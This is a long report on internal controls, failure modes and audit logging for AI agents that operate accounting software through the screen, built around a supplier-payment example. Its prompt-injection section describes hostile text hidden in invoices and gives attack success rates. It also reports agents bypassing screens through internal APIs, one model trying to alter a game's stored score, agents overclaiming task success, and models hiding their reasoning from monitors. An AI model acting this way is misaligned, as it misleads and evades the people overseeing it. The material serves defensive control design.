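| Access and authorisation | Restrict access to bot code according to people's jobs. Enforce password and cybersecurity policies. |
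| Changes | Keep an accurate inventory of unattended bots. Set up a formal process for changes. Restrict who can put changes into live use. |
| IT operations | Configure and monitor the servers that run bots. Manage incidents. Monitor and log departures from the bots' schedules. Document and implement backup and recovery policies. |

The requirements come from earlier research that drew on professionals' feedback. Eulerich and colleagues do not report whether organisations that adopt the requirements have fewer failures, so the list is best read as experienced people's view of what can go wrong.

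None of the 14 requirements deals with retiring a bot. The nearest item is a question in the paper's checklists about whether the organisation regularly reviews and updates access permissions. GSA forgot to plan for retiring its bots, and the audit's most easily counted results concern this failure.

### Applying it to AI agents

COSO's later guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), covers AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It recommends treating an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. For a GUI agent, such claims would include a statement that a payment has gone through.

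Neither of the two COSO papers quite fits GUI agents. The 2024 paper covers software that works through screens, but assumes that it follows fixed rules. The 2026 guidance covers software whose behaviour can vary, but describes it acting on other systems through APIs. In one of its examples, an agent that matches accounting records posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold, and other entries go to a person. This works if a separate program stands between the agent's proposal and the posting, but a GUI agent with permission to post can bypass the check by clicking Post itself.

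Some of the 14 requirements apply to GUI agents with little change. For example, a company still has to secure the machines that agents run on and have a procedure for incidents. Other requirements need more thought.

#### Inventories

A company can list its AI agents as it lists its bots, but it needs to record more than each agent's name. A bot does one job, whereas the same GUI agent might update suppliers on Monday and process expenses on Tuesday. COSO therefore recommends an inventory of uses that records the owner, purpose, data sources, model and version for each, although its own sample entry omits the version.

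At GSA, a new bot had to go through a privacy assessment, a questionnaire and a security review before it could run. Its developers had to write a script, so there was a natural point at which to ask for approval. New uses of a GUI agent are easy to miss because an employee can give it a new job by typing a sentence. COSO recommends periodic scans or surveys to find AI systems that staff use without permission, but a scan that finds an approved agent may not reveal that it is being used for an unapproved task. A company would also have to look at what its agents have been doing.

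The 2024 requirement covers only unattended bots, which run without a person present. That scope would be too narrow for GUI agents, because an agent working on an employee's own computer can change the same records as an unattended one.

#### Changes to the model

A bot follows a script that stays the same until somebody edits it, and change control centres on that script. Someone requests a change, others assess and test it, and a person who did not write it puts it into live use.

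An AI agent's behaviour can change even when nobody at the company has edited anything. Suppose the small company's agent normally asks a clerk before entering a bank account whose holder's name doesn't match the supplier's. The vendor then updates the model, and the new version enters the details and clicks Yes without asking. The company's instructions, the accounting program and the agent's login haven't changed, so a change log that covers only the company's own edits would have no entry for the update.

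COSO treats models as configuration items, subject to the same access and change controls as other IT assets. It wants companies to reassess the risk before a significant change affects operations, including when a vendor makes the change, and suggests that vendors may need to be required to give notice. Even with notice, a company that rents a model can test the new version before switching only if the vendor keeps the old one running in the meantime.

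In one of COSO's examples, a legal team uses AI to extract clauses from contracts. During quarterly monitoring, the team finds that a vendor's update has made the extraction worse, and it goes back to the earlier version within 24 hours. The quick reversal helps, but with quarterly checks a bad update could be in use for almost three months before anyone notices. A company whose agent pays suppliers should test each update before it goes live.

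An agent also needs more test runs than a bot, because it may succeed once and fail the next time on the same case. If a new version makes a serious mistake in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 20 independent runs is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the company would probably approve it. To be 95% confident that the mistake rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 runs without a mistake, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. Even this assumes that the test cases resemble the agent's real work.

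#### Access to the instructions

The 2024 framework restricts who can edit a bot's code. An agent's closest equivalents to that code are its standing instructions and settings. COSO recommends keeping a version history of these, with approvals and a way to restore earlier versions. It also recommends that the people who configure an AI system should not approve its output.

But restricting who can edit the instructions does not fully control which instructions the agent follows. In a prompt injection attack, text or images that the agent reads cause it to follow someone else's instructions. A dishonest supplier could put such text in an invoice without any access to the company's systems. A bot that copies the same invoice would treat the text as data.

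#### Separation of duties

Companies often have one person maintain suppliers' bank details and another make payments, so a dishonest employee cannot redirect a supplier's money without help. The Hallam Timber task gives both jobs to one agent, which changes the account number and then pays an invoice to that account. This removes the protection of dividing the work, even though two clerks may still work in the accounts office.

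Eulerich and colleagues ask organisations to check that a bot does not weaken or bypass an important control, and COSO lists conflicts between duties among the risks of agents that manage workflows. A company can prevent one agent from both changing bank details and making the payment by using separate agents with separate logins, or by having the agent change the details and a clerk make the payment. It has to decide this before giving the agent a login, because the accounting program will not stop one account from doing both.

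#### Monitoring and recovery

Bots run on schedules, so a manager can set an alarm for one that takes much longer than usual. An AI agent may take a different route through the screens each time, and a long run may only mean that it found and corrected a mistake, so the same alarm would go off too often or miss real problems. Limits on results, such as how many bank records an agent may change in a day, suit agents better. GSA's baseline monitoring was a control of this kind.

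Backup is also harder for agents. An organisation can save a bot's script and restore it later, but with a rented model it can usually save only the instructions and settings, not the model itself. If the vendor withdraws that version, the saved instructions will run on a different model and the agent may behave differently. Eulerich and colleagues also recommend a continuity plan for when bots fail, which for an agent might mean keeping enough staff who can do the work by hand.

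### Checking that a control works

COSO describes monitoring as verifying "not just that controls exist, but that they remain effective". The first check can be simple. At GSA, asking a custodian for the previous week's log review would have revealed that custodians could not open the logs.

The small company could check its agent's controls in much the same way. If its policy says a clerk reviews the agent's changes every week, a manager can ask for the latest review and trace one change back to the supplier's letter. If the policy requires tests before a model update, the manager can look for results dated before the last update went live. To check that the company removes access on time, the manager can try the login of an agent the company no longer uses.

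Records alone can't show whether a reviewer would notice a mistake. COSO suggests simulated attacks and tests with hypothetical data. For example, the company could put a wrong account number into a test copy of its accounts and see whether the clerk catches it. Somebody other than the agent's owner should run the test, since the owner has reason to hope it goes well.

Some controls will prove unrealistic, as GSA's managers said many of theirs were. The company could then replace a full weekly review with a check of ten randomly chosen changes, and record who approved the replacement and why.

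## Do AI agents avoid the failures that broke the bots?

GUI agents avoid some of these failures. They can usually find a button that has moved or been relabeled, which many bots could not. Slow pages and unexpected dialog boxes still cause trouble. Agents also fail in ways that scripted bots don't, such as misreading the goal or following instructions hidden in a web page. The newest agents complete much more of their work than those of mid-2026, but their remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice than a bot that has stopped.

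Researchers have studied this by giving an agent a task, altering the interface and giving it the same task again. The main experiments didn't include a scripted bot, so the comparison between agents and bots depends partly on what we know about how bots work.

### Moved buttons and new labels

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (*GUI-Perturbed*, 2026) took 390 steps from saved web pages. At each step, a model was given one screenshot and had to pick where to click. The researchers then changed the pages' visual style and shuffled their buttons. When the instruction named its target, accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points across three models, and the drop was statistically significant for just one. A bot that clicks fixed coordinates would have missed any button that had moved.

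The average change is small because gains and losses largely cancel out. For a model called GTA1, 126 of 1,560 clicks went from right to wrong after the redesign, while 118 went from wrong to right. Some of this may be random variation. But a company still needs to retest its own task after a redesign, because that task may no longer work even if the agent's overall accuracy is the same.

Shrinking the page to 70% zoom lowered scores more, by 3 to 8 points. All three models had only 7 billion parameters, so the larger models in commercial agents probably do better.

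Changing a field's internal name can stop a bot, but it wouldn't affect an agent that works from screenshots. An agent that reads the page's code would see the new name but could probably work out what it meant.

An update can even help an agent, which, unlike a scripted bot, can benefit from a clearer screen. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that redesigning the screens alone raised the success rates of all the agents tested. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) ran two models on four releases of each of six desktop programs. Both models did better on the newest release than on the oldest in every program, and one model's success rate on the mapping program QGIS rose from 33% to 65%. These agents sent commands through programming interfaces and didn't use the screen, so this is only indirect evidence about GUI agents.

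### Pop-ups, delays and new rules

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten websites built for the study, with 149 tasks, using a clean version of each site and six altered ones. Each agent's score was the share of checkpoints it passed, such as opening the right page or filling in a form correctly.

| Change to the website | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
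| Clutter and decoy elements in the page's code | 50% |
| Clicks and typing fail at random 35% of the time | 46% |
| Altered text sizes, rotated elements and shifted positions | 46% |
| Pop-up windows interrupt the task | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page doesn't say so | 26% |

Graduate students in computer science scored 100% on every version and needed only seven to ten actions per task on average.

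The new clicking rule hurt the agents' performance most, and they often repeated a single click that had already failed. A scripted bot would also fail, but it would stay fixed once a developer changed one click to two in the script. An agent might have to work out the rule again on every run.

Most of the models in StressWeb date from 2025. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents built on newer models, using 207 web and phone tasks and 42 kinds of disturbance. Six agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the seventh used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Compared with the same tasks without disturbance, delays and interruptions cut the success rate by 35%, misleading or contradictory content by 27%, controls that behaved unexpectedly by 23%, and changes in appearance by 16%. All seven agents did worse under disturbance, and the strongest agent's success rate fell from 86%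 to 71%. On phones, an incoming call or a notification banner could reduce an agent's success rate to zero.

RealGUINoise counted a task as a success if any of three attempts worked. This overstates how reliable the agents would be in practice, since a company can't pay an invoice three times and keep the best result. On the other hand, the agents could take only ten actions per attempt, which left little room to recover from a disturbance, although people completed the sample tasks within the same limit.

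*D-GARA* (2025), an earlier experiment on Android phones, also reports that interruptions lowered success, by more than 17.5% on average, though the models tested are now old. So the evidence that dialogs and delays still affect agents is fairly consistent, but the size of the effect on today's best models is unknown.

These experiments are weaker evidence of how agents cope with a real office over several years. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that robustness tests mostly use artificial or temporary changes and leave out lasting differences between users' screens. For example, one clerk may sort the supplier list by name and another by the balance owed.

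### The screen can change before the click

A scripted bot usually finds its button and clicks almost at once. An agent takes a screenshot, processes it for several seconds and then clicks. Suppose that during those seconds a colleague adds a supplier called Hallam Glass, which appears at the top of the search results and pushes Hallam Timber down a row. The agent clicks where Hallam Timber was in the screenshot and opens Hallam Glass instead.

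Security engineers call this a time-of-check/time-of-use failure, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, warn that even a short delay can cause one. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, break the problem down into four moments:

- *E*: the interface changes.
- *O*: a new picture of the screen becomes available to the agent.
- *D*: the agent commits to an action and can no longer revise it.
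- *A*: the application receives the action.

An agent can fail at several points. A message may appear and vanish before the agent takes a screenshot. The agent may commit to an action based on an old screenshot when a newer one is available. The screen may change between *D* and *A*, when it is too late to revise the action. The action may also arrive after the deadline.

Chen and Wang ran five tasks under three conditions to separate bad timing from bad judgement. In "Paused", the screen did not change while the agent thought. In "Replay", the agent saw the screen changing, but an action that was right at the start still counted. In "Live", the action had to be right when the application received it.

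In one task, the agent had to click a notification within 4 seconds, but it took 5.3 seconds to respond. It succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial and failed every Live trial. Agents also failed when they met the deadline. When the target was a moving balloon, success fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live, because each click landed where the balloon had been. Another agent's success rate fell from 96% in Replay to 29% in Live.

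The test closest to office work used a banner that moved a button two seconds after the page appeared. The agent missed the button in all 100 trials when it clicked the position it had originally chosen. It hit the button in all 100 when the program controlling it used a newer screenshot to update the position just before sending the click. This update typically took about a thousandth of a second.

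Asking the model to start again with a new screenshot was less reliable. It worked in 98 or 99 out of 100 trials when the screen changed once and then stayed still. But with a slowly moving balloon, all 100 trials failed when the model started again, though all 100 had succeeded without it, because the extra thinking time let the balloon move further.

Chen and Wang designed these tasks to make timing matter and used fairly small models on a single local machine, so the 0% results aren't estimates for office software, which mostly waits for its user. Their quick updates were specific to each task and couldn't help when the right decision changed, as when a trading signal reversed in one task. But the experiment shows that an agent can pass a test in which the screen waits and then fail at the same task in live use.

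A company could reduce the risk by having the controlling program check, just before each important click, that the intended button or row is still under the pointer. A bot with a name-based selector does something similar whenever it looks up an element.

### Misread goals and side effects

Unlike a bot, an agent has to interpret the goal it is given, and it can misread it. If Hallam Timber's letter says that the new account opens on 1 January, an agent might enter the details correctly in December and send a payment to an account that doesn't exist yet.

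Agents are known to have trouble keeping track of such conditions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists this among the failures seen in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, adds on its page *Computer Use* that agents repeat earlier work, miss updates and act on out-of-date plans. In an accounts office, repeating earlier work could mean paying a supplier twice.

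Disturbances also made all seven agents more likely to do something unsafe. For each task in RealGUINoise, the researchers listed harmful actions and consequences in advance. The agent running on Opus 4.8 avoided them in 98.6% of runs on clean interfaces but only 78.6% of runs on disturbed ones. An AI judge scored the runs, but it agreed with people 97% of the time in a pilot. The disturbances were meant to be everyday ones, although some imitated deceptive designs such as a fake search bar.

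Some agents bypass the screen. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 booking a hotel suite in OSWorld 2.0 by finding the website's internal API and sending the reservation there. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change a game's stored score instead of playing the game. Steelman Labs is a startup building a different kind of agent, so it has an interest in these examples, but they still matter for oversight because an agent that bypasses the screen can also bypass the warnings and approval boxes on it.

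### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is another risk that bots didn't face, and browser agents are especially exposed to it. Anthropic notes that every web page, document and advertisement an agent reads could contain an attack, and that an agent can do many things an attacker might want, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

The measured rates have fallen, though the tests differ too much to give a single trend. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, however, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and over 200 attempts the rate reached 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them.

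Claude Opus 5, which came out later in 2026, did far better. The news site The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in resistance to prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety.

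Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% with 95% confidence, if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. Real attackers don't choose at random, and they can keep trying against an agent that reads hundreds of invoices a week. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A company should therefore limit what an agent can do after reading an outsider's document, by restricting its login or requiring confirmation.

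### How good are the newest agents?

In July 2026, Steelman Labs wrote that computer use was far from solved, because the best model completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Two months later, Furze (2026) wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that "computer use has, for the most part, been solved". Differences in the models, tasks and scoring explain much of this disagreement.

Steelman's figure came from Claude Opus 4.8. Furze, an education consultant, was writing about Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in August and September. Furze's article relied on a few simple examples, most of them from writing the article itself. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) instead tests whole workflows that cross several applications and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

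The difference in difficulty is large. On the older OSWorld-Verified benchmark, the developers of several models report scores above the human level, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). But Epoch AI, a research organisation, says that a near-perfect score on the original OSWorld shows only that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux. Someone who uses an agent for such tasks might reasonably call computer use solved.

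OSWorld 2.0 also has two scores. Epoch AI explains that the whole-task score counts only tasks where the agent passed every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passed. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. An agent that enters Hallam Timber's new bank details correctly and then pays the wrong invoice could earn a good partial score.

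On both measures, agents have improved quickly. Snorkel's leaderboard gives Claude Opus 5 a whole-task score of 44.3% and a partial score of 77.7%. The newest results are for a revised version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1, without the tasks that need internet access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, gives these partial scores:

| Model | Partial score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
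| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Anthropic doesn't give whole-task scores for this version. Fable 5.2's whole-task score is probably well above the 44.3% that Opus 5 achieved on the earlier version, but its 89.3% is a partial score, not the share of tasks it finishes.

Scores have improved similarly on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of long professional tasks, which allows commands as well as clicks. The best score was 26.2% in July, and the best on a newer version of the benchmark is 47.5%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in a simulation, down from about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

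Small gaps between models' scores are weak evidence that one model is better. Snorkel lists Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, with whole-task scores of 44.3% and 31.4%. Steel, which tracks published results, warns that the benchmark's tasks and grading differ between releases. Most of the top entries on Snorkel's leaderboard also send actions in batches, without seeing the screen between actions, so a high-scoring agent could be more exposed to the timing problem.

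### Why long tasks are hard

If each step has a probability *p* of being right, steps fail independently, and nobody corrects an error, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would finish a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). OSWorld 2.0 tasks take about 318 actions on average, according to Steel, and the same agent would finish about 4% of tasks that long.

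The best agents do much better than that because they make fewer errors, or notice and correct more of them. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *c* the share of errors that the agent notices and fully repairs. The chance of finishing correctly is then:

P(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, this gives:

| Errors repaired | 50 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
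| None | 61% | 4% |
| Half | 78% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 53% |
| 90% | 95% | 73% |

Success on long tasks depends heavily on whether the agent repairs its errors. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps finishes 4% of 318-step tasks if it repairs none of them and 73% if it repairs nine in ten.

By the same formula, over a 318-step task, Opus 4.8's whole-task score of 20.6% corresponds to one uncorrected error in about every 200 steps, and Opus 5's 44.3% corresponds to one in about 390. The rate of uncorrected errors would thus have fallen by almost half. This comparison is rough because tasks vary in length, models take different numbers of steps, and the two results may not come from the same release of the benchmark.

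Real errors are not independent either. An agent that misreads the goal will get many steps wrong together, and retrying won't help if it misreads the goal the same way each time. Extra time alone doesn't seem to be enough, since GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks in Steel's figures whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Some errors can't be repaired within the task. An agent that notices the wrong account number before clicking Post can correct it, but after that it may have to ask a bank to return the money.

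### Keeping bots for stable screens

Microsoft suggests that companies keep their RPA bots where screens are stable and use agents where layouts change or decisions are more complex. For example, a bot could handle most of a process and an agent could handle a web form that keeps changing. Microsoft says this reduces maintenance and improves reliability, but it gives no measurements.

If a bot already works, replacing it with an agent would add the risks of misread goals and prompt injection for little benefit.

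Deciding which screens are stable is harder. The accounting program's supplier form may stay the same for five years and then change overnight. A company could let the bot run until it raises an error and then hand the task to an agent, but the agent might take over a half-filled form. The bot's silent errors would also never trigger a handover.

Automatic handovers can also hide screen changes that people would have noticed when the bot stopped. If an agent gets past a changed screen every night, nobody may look at that screen for months, even if it contains a new warning. Each handover should therefore trigger a notice to the process owner, who can decide whether to repair the script.

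It may be better to divide the work by consequence as well as by stability. For Hallam Timber, an agent with no access to the accounting program could read the supplier's letter and fill in a short form with the supplier's number, sort code and account number. A separate program could check the form against the company's rules, and a bot could then enter the details. If the letter contained an attack, it could at worst produce a wrong form, since the agent would have no way to click Post. The company would still have to verify the new account number with the supplier, because a correctly completed form can contain a fraudster's details.

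This design keeps the bot's weaknesses, including its need for maintenance, and adds an agent to look after. It makes most sense for tasks where the material to be read varies a lot but the final entry is always the same. It would not suit Graebel, Microsoft's relocation customer, if the screens vary as well as the emails.

### Rarer failures that are harder to notice

When a bot would stop with an error, an agent looks for another way to do the task. If it picks the wrong one, it may carry on and report success. In StressWeb, agents claimed more successes than they had achieved, even on the clean websites. On the altered websites, they claimed in the worst case to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as they had.

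When agents in RealGUINoise completed a task on both the clean and the disturbed interface, their actions still differed greatly between the two. An unusual sequence of actions is therefore not a reliable sign of failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bot fails on 80 of every 1,000 payments and stops with an error on 76 of them, leaving four silent mistakes. An agent fails on only 20 but reports success on 12 of those. The agent has cut failures by three quarters but tripled the number of undetected wrong payments. No experiment has compared bots and agents this way, so the real trade-off could be better or worse.

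Spot checks are also less likely to catch errors when errors are rarer. If 8% of an agent's changes are wrong, a clerk who checks ten at random each week has a 57% chance of finding a mistake that week. If the error rate falls to 1%, the chance falls to about 10%. After several clean weeks, the clerk may reasonably conclude that the checks aren't worth the time, even though an agent making 400 changes a week would still get about four wrong.

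## What must a log contain to reconstruct what an agent did?

When a clerk's spot check finds a wrong payment, someone has to work out how the agent made it and whether it made the same mistake elsewhere. They need a record of what the agent saw, what it did, what reason it gave, and what changed in the application. Commercial agent logs mostly cover the first three. The accounting program usually records the change in a separate log, which the customer has to match to the agent's.

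### The four records

The log should include the input that the model received, whether that was a screenshot, an accessibility tree or a page's code. A video of the display may differ from that input, because the model may have chosen where to click from a screenshot taken several seconds earlier or from an accessibility tree that didn't match the display.

A log must record the agent's clicks and keystrokes, with the time of each and the element it landed on. It must also include the text the model wrote to explain each action and any resulting change in the application's data, such as an invoice going from unpaid to paid.

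The software that runs the agent produces the first two records, and the model produces the reason. Only the application can supply the record of what changed, so that record depends least on the agent's account of itself being accurate.

### One click, logged two ways

At step 20 of the Hallam Timber task, the agent clicks Post to pay the invoice. A log that keeps only coordinates would have this entry:

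```
2026-12-03  10:42:17  click  x=412  y=630  result=OK
```

Position 412, 630 was the Post button only because of where the window was. If a clerk had dragged the window to the left, the same position could have been the Cancel button or empty desktop. A reader also needs to know which grid the numbers refer to, because the same point can have different coordinates in a screenshot and on a scaled high-resolution display. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes mixing up these grids as a common failure. The "OK" confirms only that the program sent the click. Chen and colleagues call a click "weakly semantic" but note that it can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

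A full entry for the same click might look like this:

```
Task T-0917, step 20
Model version: 2026-11-09

SAW
  Screenshot taken 10:42:14, file 0917-20.png
  Window "Pay invoice": Hallam Timber, invoice 2087,
  £1,840.00, from Main current account

DID
  10:42:17  Clicked x=412, y=630 on a 1280 x 800 display
  Element under pointer: button "Post", enabled

REASON GIVEN (model's words)
  "The supplier, invoice and amount match the request."

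CHANGED (from the accounting program's log)
  10:42:19  Payment 5521 posted by login AGENT01
  Invoice 2087: Unpaid -> Paid, £1,840.00
  Paid to: 00-12-34 00314417
```

An auditor could use this entry to find a mistake made sixteen steps earlier. Suppose the agent had opened Hallam Tiling at step 4 and entered the new bank details there. At step 20 the screen would still show Hallam Timber, invoice 2087 and £1,840, and the entry would record the same click and reason. Only the account in the last line would differ, because the program would have paid Hallam Timber's old account.

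The entry gives separate times for the screenshot and the click because the screen can change between them. A reviewer who sees a three-second gap knows to ask whether the button was still there when the agent clicked.

Nineteen of the twenty-one actions change nothing in the company's records, so a screenshot and the name of the element are probably enough for those. But the logging program can't always tell in advance which click will change something, so it is safer to record every action in full detail at first and trim the record after matching it with the application's own log.

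### Why the stated reason is weak evidence

The reason given in the entry may not describe what led to the click, because the model generates it as it generates any other text. If the request had been for £1,480 and the agent had misread it, the agent could still have written that the amount matched. A busy reviewer may be tempted to read only the reason, because it is the easiest part of the entry to read, and would then miss the error. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

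Reasons are more useful for diagnosing a mistake once the other records have revealed it. If the model wrote "open Hallam Timber" and the click landed on Hallam Tiling, the agent probably aimed badly, and checking the row before each click might help. If it wrote "open Hallam Tiling", it probably chose the wrong supplier, and clicking more accurately wouldn't help.

### What Copilot Studio records

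Microsoft's Copilot Studio has a fairly detailed log. For each run, a manager can open a transcript with the model's reasoning messages and a screenshot for every action. By default, the product also stores a fuller set of logs in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. Microsoft lists what the viewer can then see:

- a session replay, which is a series of screenshots with controls for moving through them
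- the type, coordinates and time of each action, with its screenshot and the user context
- the instructions and inputs, the length of the run, the number of actions and the average time per action
- the number of times the agent escalated to a person
- the machine, its login, the credentials used, and the websites and applications the agent opened.

The viewer can also export the session's logs for review elsewhere.

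In Microsoft's example, a run produces an unexpected update and the team can't tell whether the agent misread the screen, clicked the wrong control or met a hidden pop-up. A replay should help the team work out which happened. But the team must first know about the update, and none of the listed fields records the change in the application's data. If the agent had opened Hallam Tiling's record by mistake, the replay would show it typing the correct numbers into a normal-looking form, and a reviewer would have to notice the wrong name at the top.

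The escalation count has a similar limit, since it doesn't show what the agent asked or how the person answered. It could still help a manager choose which runs to review. For example, if company policy requires the agent to ask before changing bank details, a run that changed them with no escalations is worth checking.

Customers can choose how much the fuller log contains. "All data", the default, includes screenshots, and "Data without screenshots" leaves them out. "Minimal" currently does the same as "Data without screenshots", though Microsoft says this may change. These settings don't affect the transcript, which still includes screenshots.

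The default retention time is seven days, but customers can extend it to up to about 64 years or keep the logs forever. A week is short for payments, because a supplier may not complain about missing money until the invoice is overdue. By then the session replay could be gone, although the transcript may still hold the basic log and screenshots.

Keeping logs longer uses more of the customer's Dataverse storage. If each of the twenty-one actions produced a half-megabyte screenshot, one payment would take about 10 megabytes, and 400 payments a week would take roughly 220 gigabytes a year. These sizes are invented, but storage use on this scale could lead a company to keep the text of its logs longer than the screenshots.

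An optional setting also sends run logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, which could make an auditor less dependent on the agent's owner. In a presentation from the tool's preview period, Microsoft said that only the owner could open an agent's history of screenshots and messages, so an auditor would have had to get that history from the person whose agent was under review.

### When the log omits changes to the log

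A company also needs a record of changes to the agent's settings, particularly the settings that control logging. For *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Datadog Security Labs created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched Microsoft's audit log for the changes. Four kinds of event that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged were missing. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off a log that included its conversations, shared the agent with other employees or published a new version without leaving the expected audit record.

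Microsoft rated the problem important and fixed all four by October 2025. Datadog then found that two of them, the login and logging changes, had become unreliable again. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, but Datadog reported it was still occurring.

These were failures to log administrative changes, not clicks, and Datadog didn't report that anyone had exploited them. A company can usefully copy the test by turning off an agent's logging for a minute and checking whether the audit log shows who did it.

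### Amazon's recordings and Anthropic's transcripts

Amazon's AgentCore service gives agents a web browser in the cloud and can record what happens in it. According to AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*, a recording contains changes to the page's structure, clicks, scrolling, form entries, error messages and the browser's network traffic. The customer has to turn recording on and supply the storage. A supervisor can also watch a session live and take control of it.

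Network traffic lets this log record the application's activity more directly than screenshots do. If the accounting program were a website, clicking Post would send a request to its server, perhaps with the invoice number and amount, and the recording could include the request and the server's reply. That would recover some of the information an API call supplies. But the server might accept a payment and reject it later, so the recording doesn't replace the accounting log. It also covers only the browser, so it doesn't help with an old desktop program.

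Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes how companies on the Enterprise plan can use the Compliance API to retrieve records of employees' sessions, including those in the Claude in Chrome browser extension. The records contain the user's prompts, Claude's replies, its tool calls and the text of the results. They omit Claude's thinking and replace each image with a note that the content is not shown.

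For an agent that clicks by coordinates, the transcript could therefore record a click at (412, 630) without the screenshot showing what was there. Anthropic acknowledges that for sessions on users' machines, the transcript covers Claude's instructions and output but not the effects on the computer.

Anthropic keeps these local transcripts for six years by default, while Copilot Studio keeps its fuller logs for seven days. A reviewer investigating a payment made months ago might find Claude's text without the screenshots, or find that Copilot Studio's replay has expired.

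Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can also stream events to a company's security tools. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says that these events show whether a person approved each action or the software approved it automatically. The transcripts and the event stream share an account identifier, so a reviewer can link them. In its guidance for Cowork administrators, Anthropic warns that the stream doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

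### Activity missing from the audit log

Some products have gone on sale without a central record of what the agent did. Syracuse University kept Claude Cowork turned off for its staff and students because Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API and data exports didn't capture its activity. The university's *Claude Cowork* calls this the most critical concern, since the conversation history existed only on each user's computer.

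Anthropic has since closed much of that gap. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced session records for both products, and Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* dates the service for local sessions to 11 August 2026. The records still exclude Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud or through another company's cloud platform, as well as local sessions covered by a customer's arrangement that Anthropic retain no data.

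According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, the Atlas browser, which included an agent, produced no Compliance API logs and had no connection to security-monitoring or legal-discovery systems. OpenAI advised against using it with regulated, confidential or production data. Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, and OpenAI moved the browser into its ChatGPT desktop app, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026).

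An agent's activity may not appear in the log that covers the vendor's chat product. A company can check by giving each agent a harmless task and looking for it in the central log. The check is worth repeating when a vendor moves an agent into another app.

### Tactile

Tactile, an open-source tool released in July 2026, is designed to replace coordinates with named targets. It sits between an agent and the computer, works best on macOS and has early support for Windows.

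Tactile first reads the accessibility tree. It can also recognise text in the screenshot and, where neither source is reliable, fall back on regions of the image. It combines these into a ranked list of possible targets, each with its name or text, position, state, available actions and information source. The agent might then choose the enabled button labelled "Post". If the button supports a direct press through the accessibility system, Tactile can press it without moving the pointer. Otherwise it clicks the button's current position.

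After an action that should change something, Tactile looks again for evidence of success, such as a closed dialog or a new field value. If the evidence is weak, it records that and doesn't treat the step as confirmed.

The resulting log can help locate the cause of a mistake. Suppose the agent opens Hallam Tiling instead of Hallam Timber. The log could show that Hallam Timber was missing from what Tactile read, that Tactile filtered it out or ranked it too low, or that the agent chose it correctly and the click went wrong. A wrong choice of tool settings would need a different fix from a wrong click.

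When the model reads a filtered list of elements, the log should keep both that list and the full observation. In a recorded run of an agent scheduling a Zoom meeting, the first view had 52 possible targets after filtering, but a later view with the date picker open had 468 elements. Tactile saves the full view separately so that a developer can find items the model never received.

Liu and colleagues tested the tool with OpenAI's Codex on tasks in the style of the macOSWorld benchmark. Codex had up to 100 steps for each task.

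| Tasks | Codex alone | Codex with Tactile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Good accessibility information | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Limited accessibility information | 27.8% | 33.3% |

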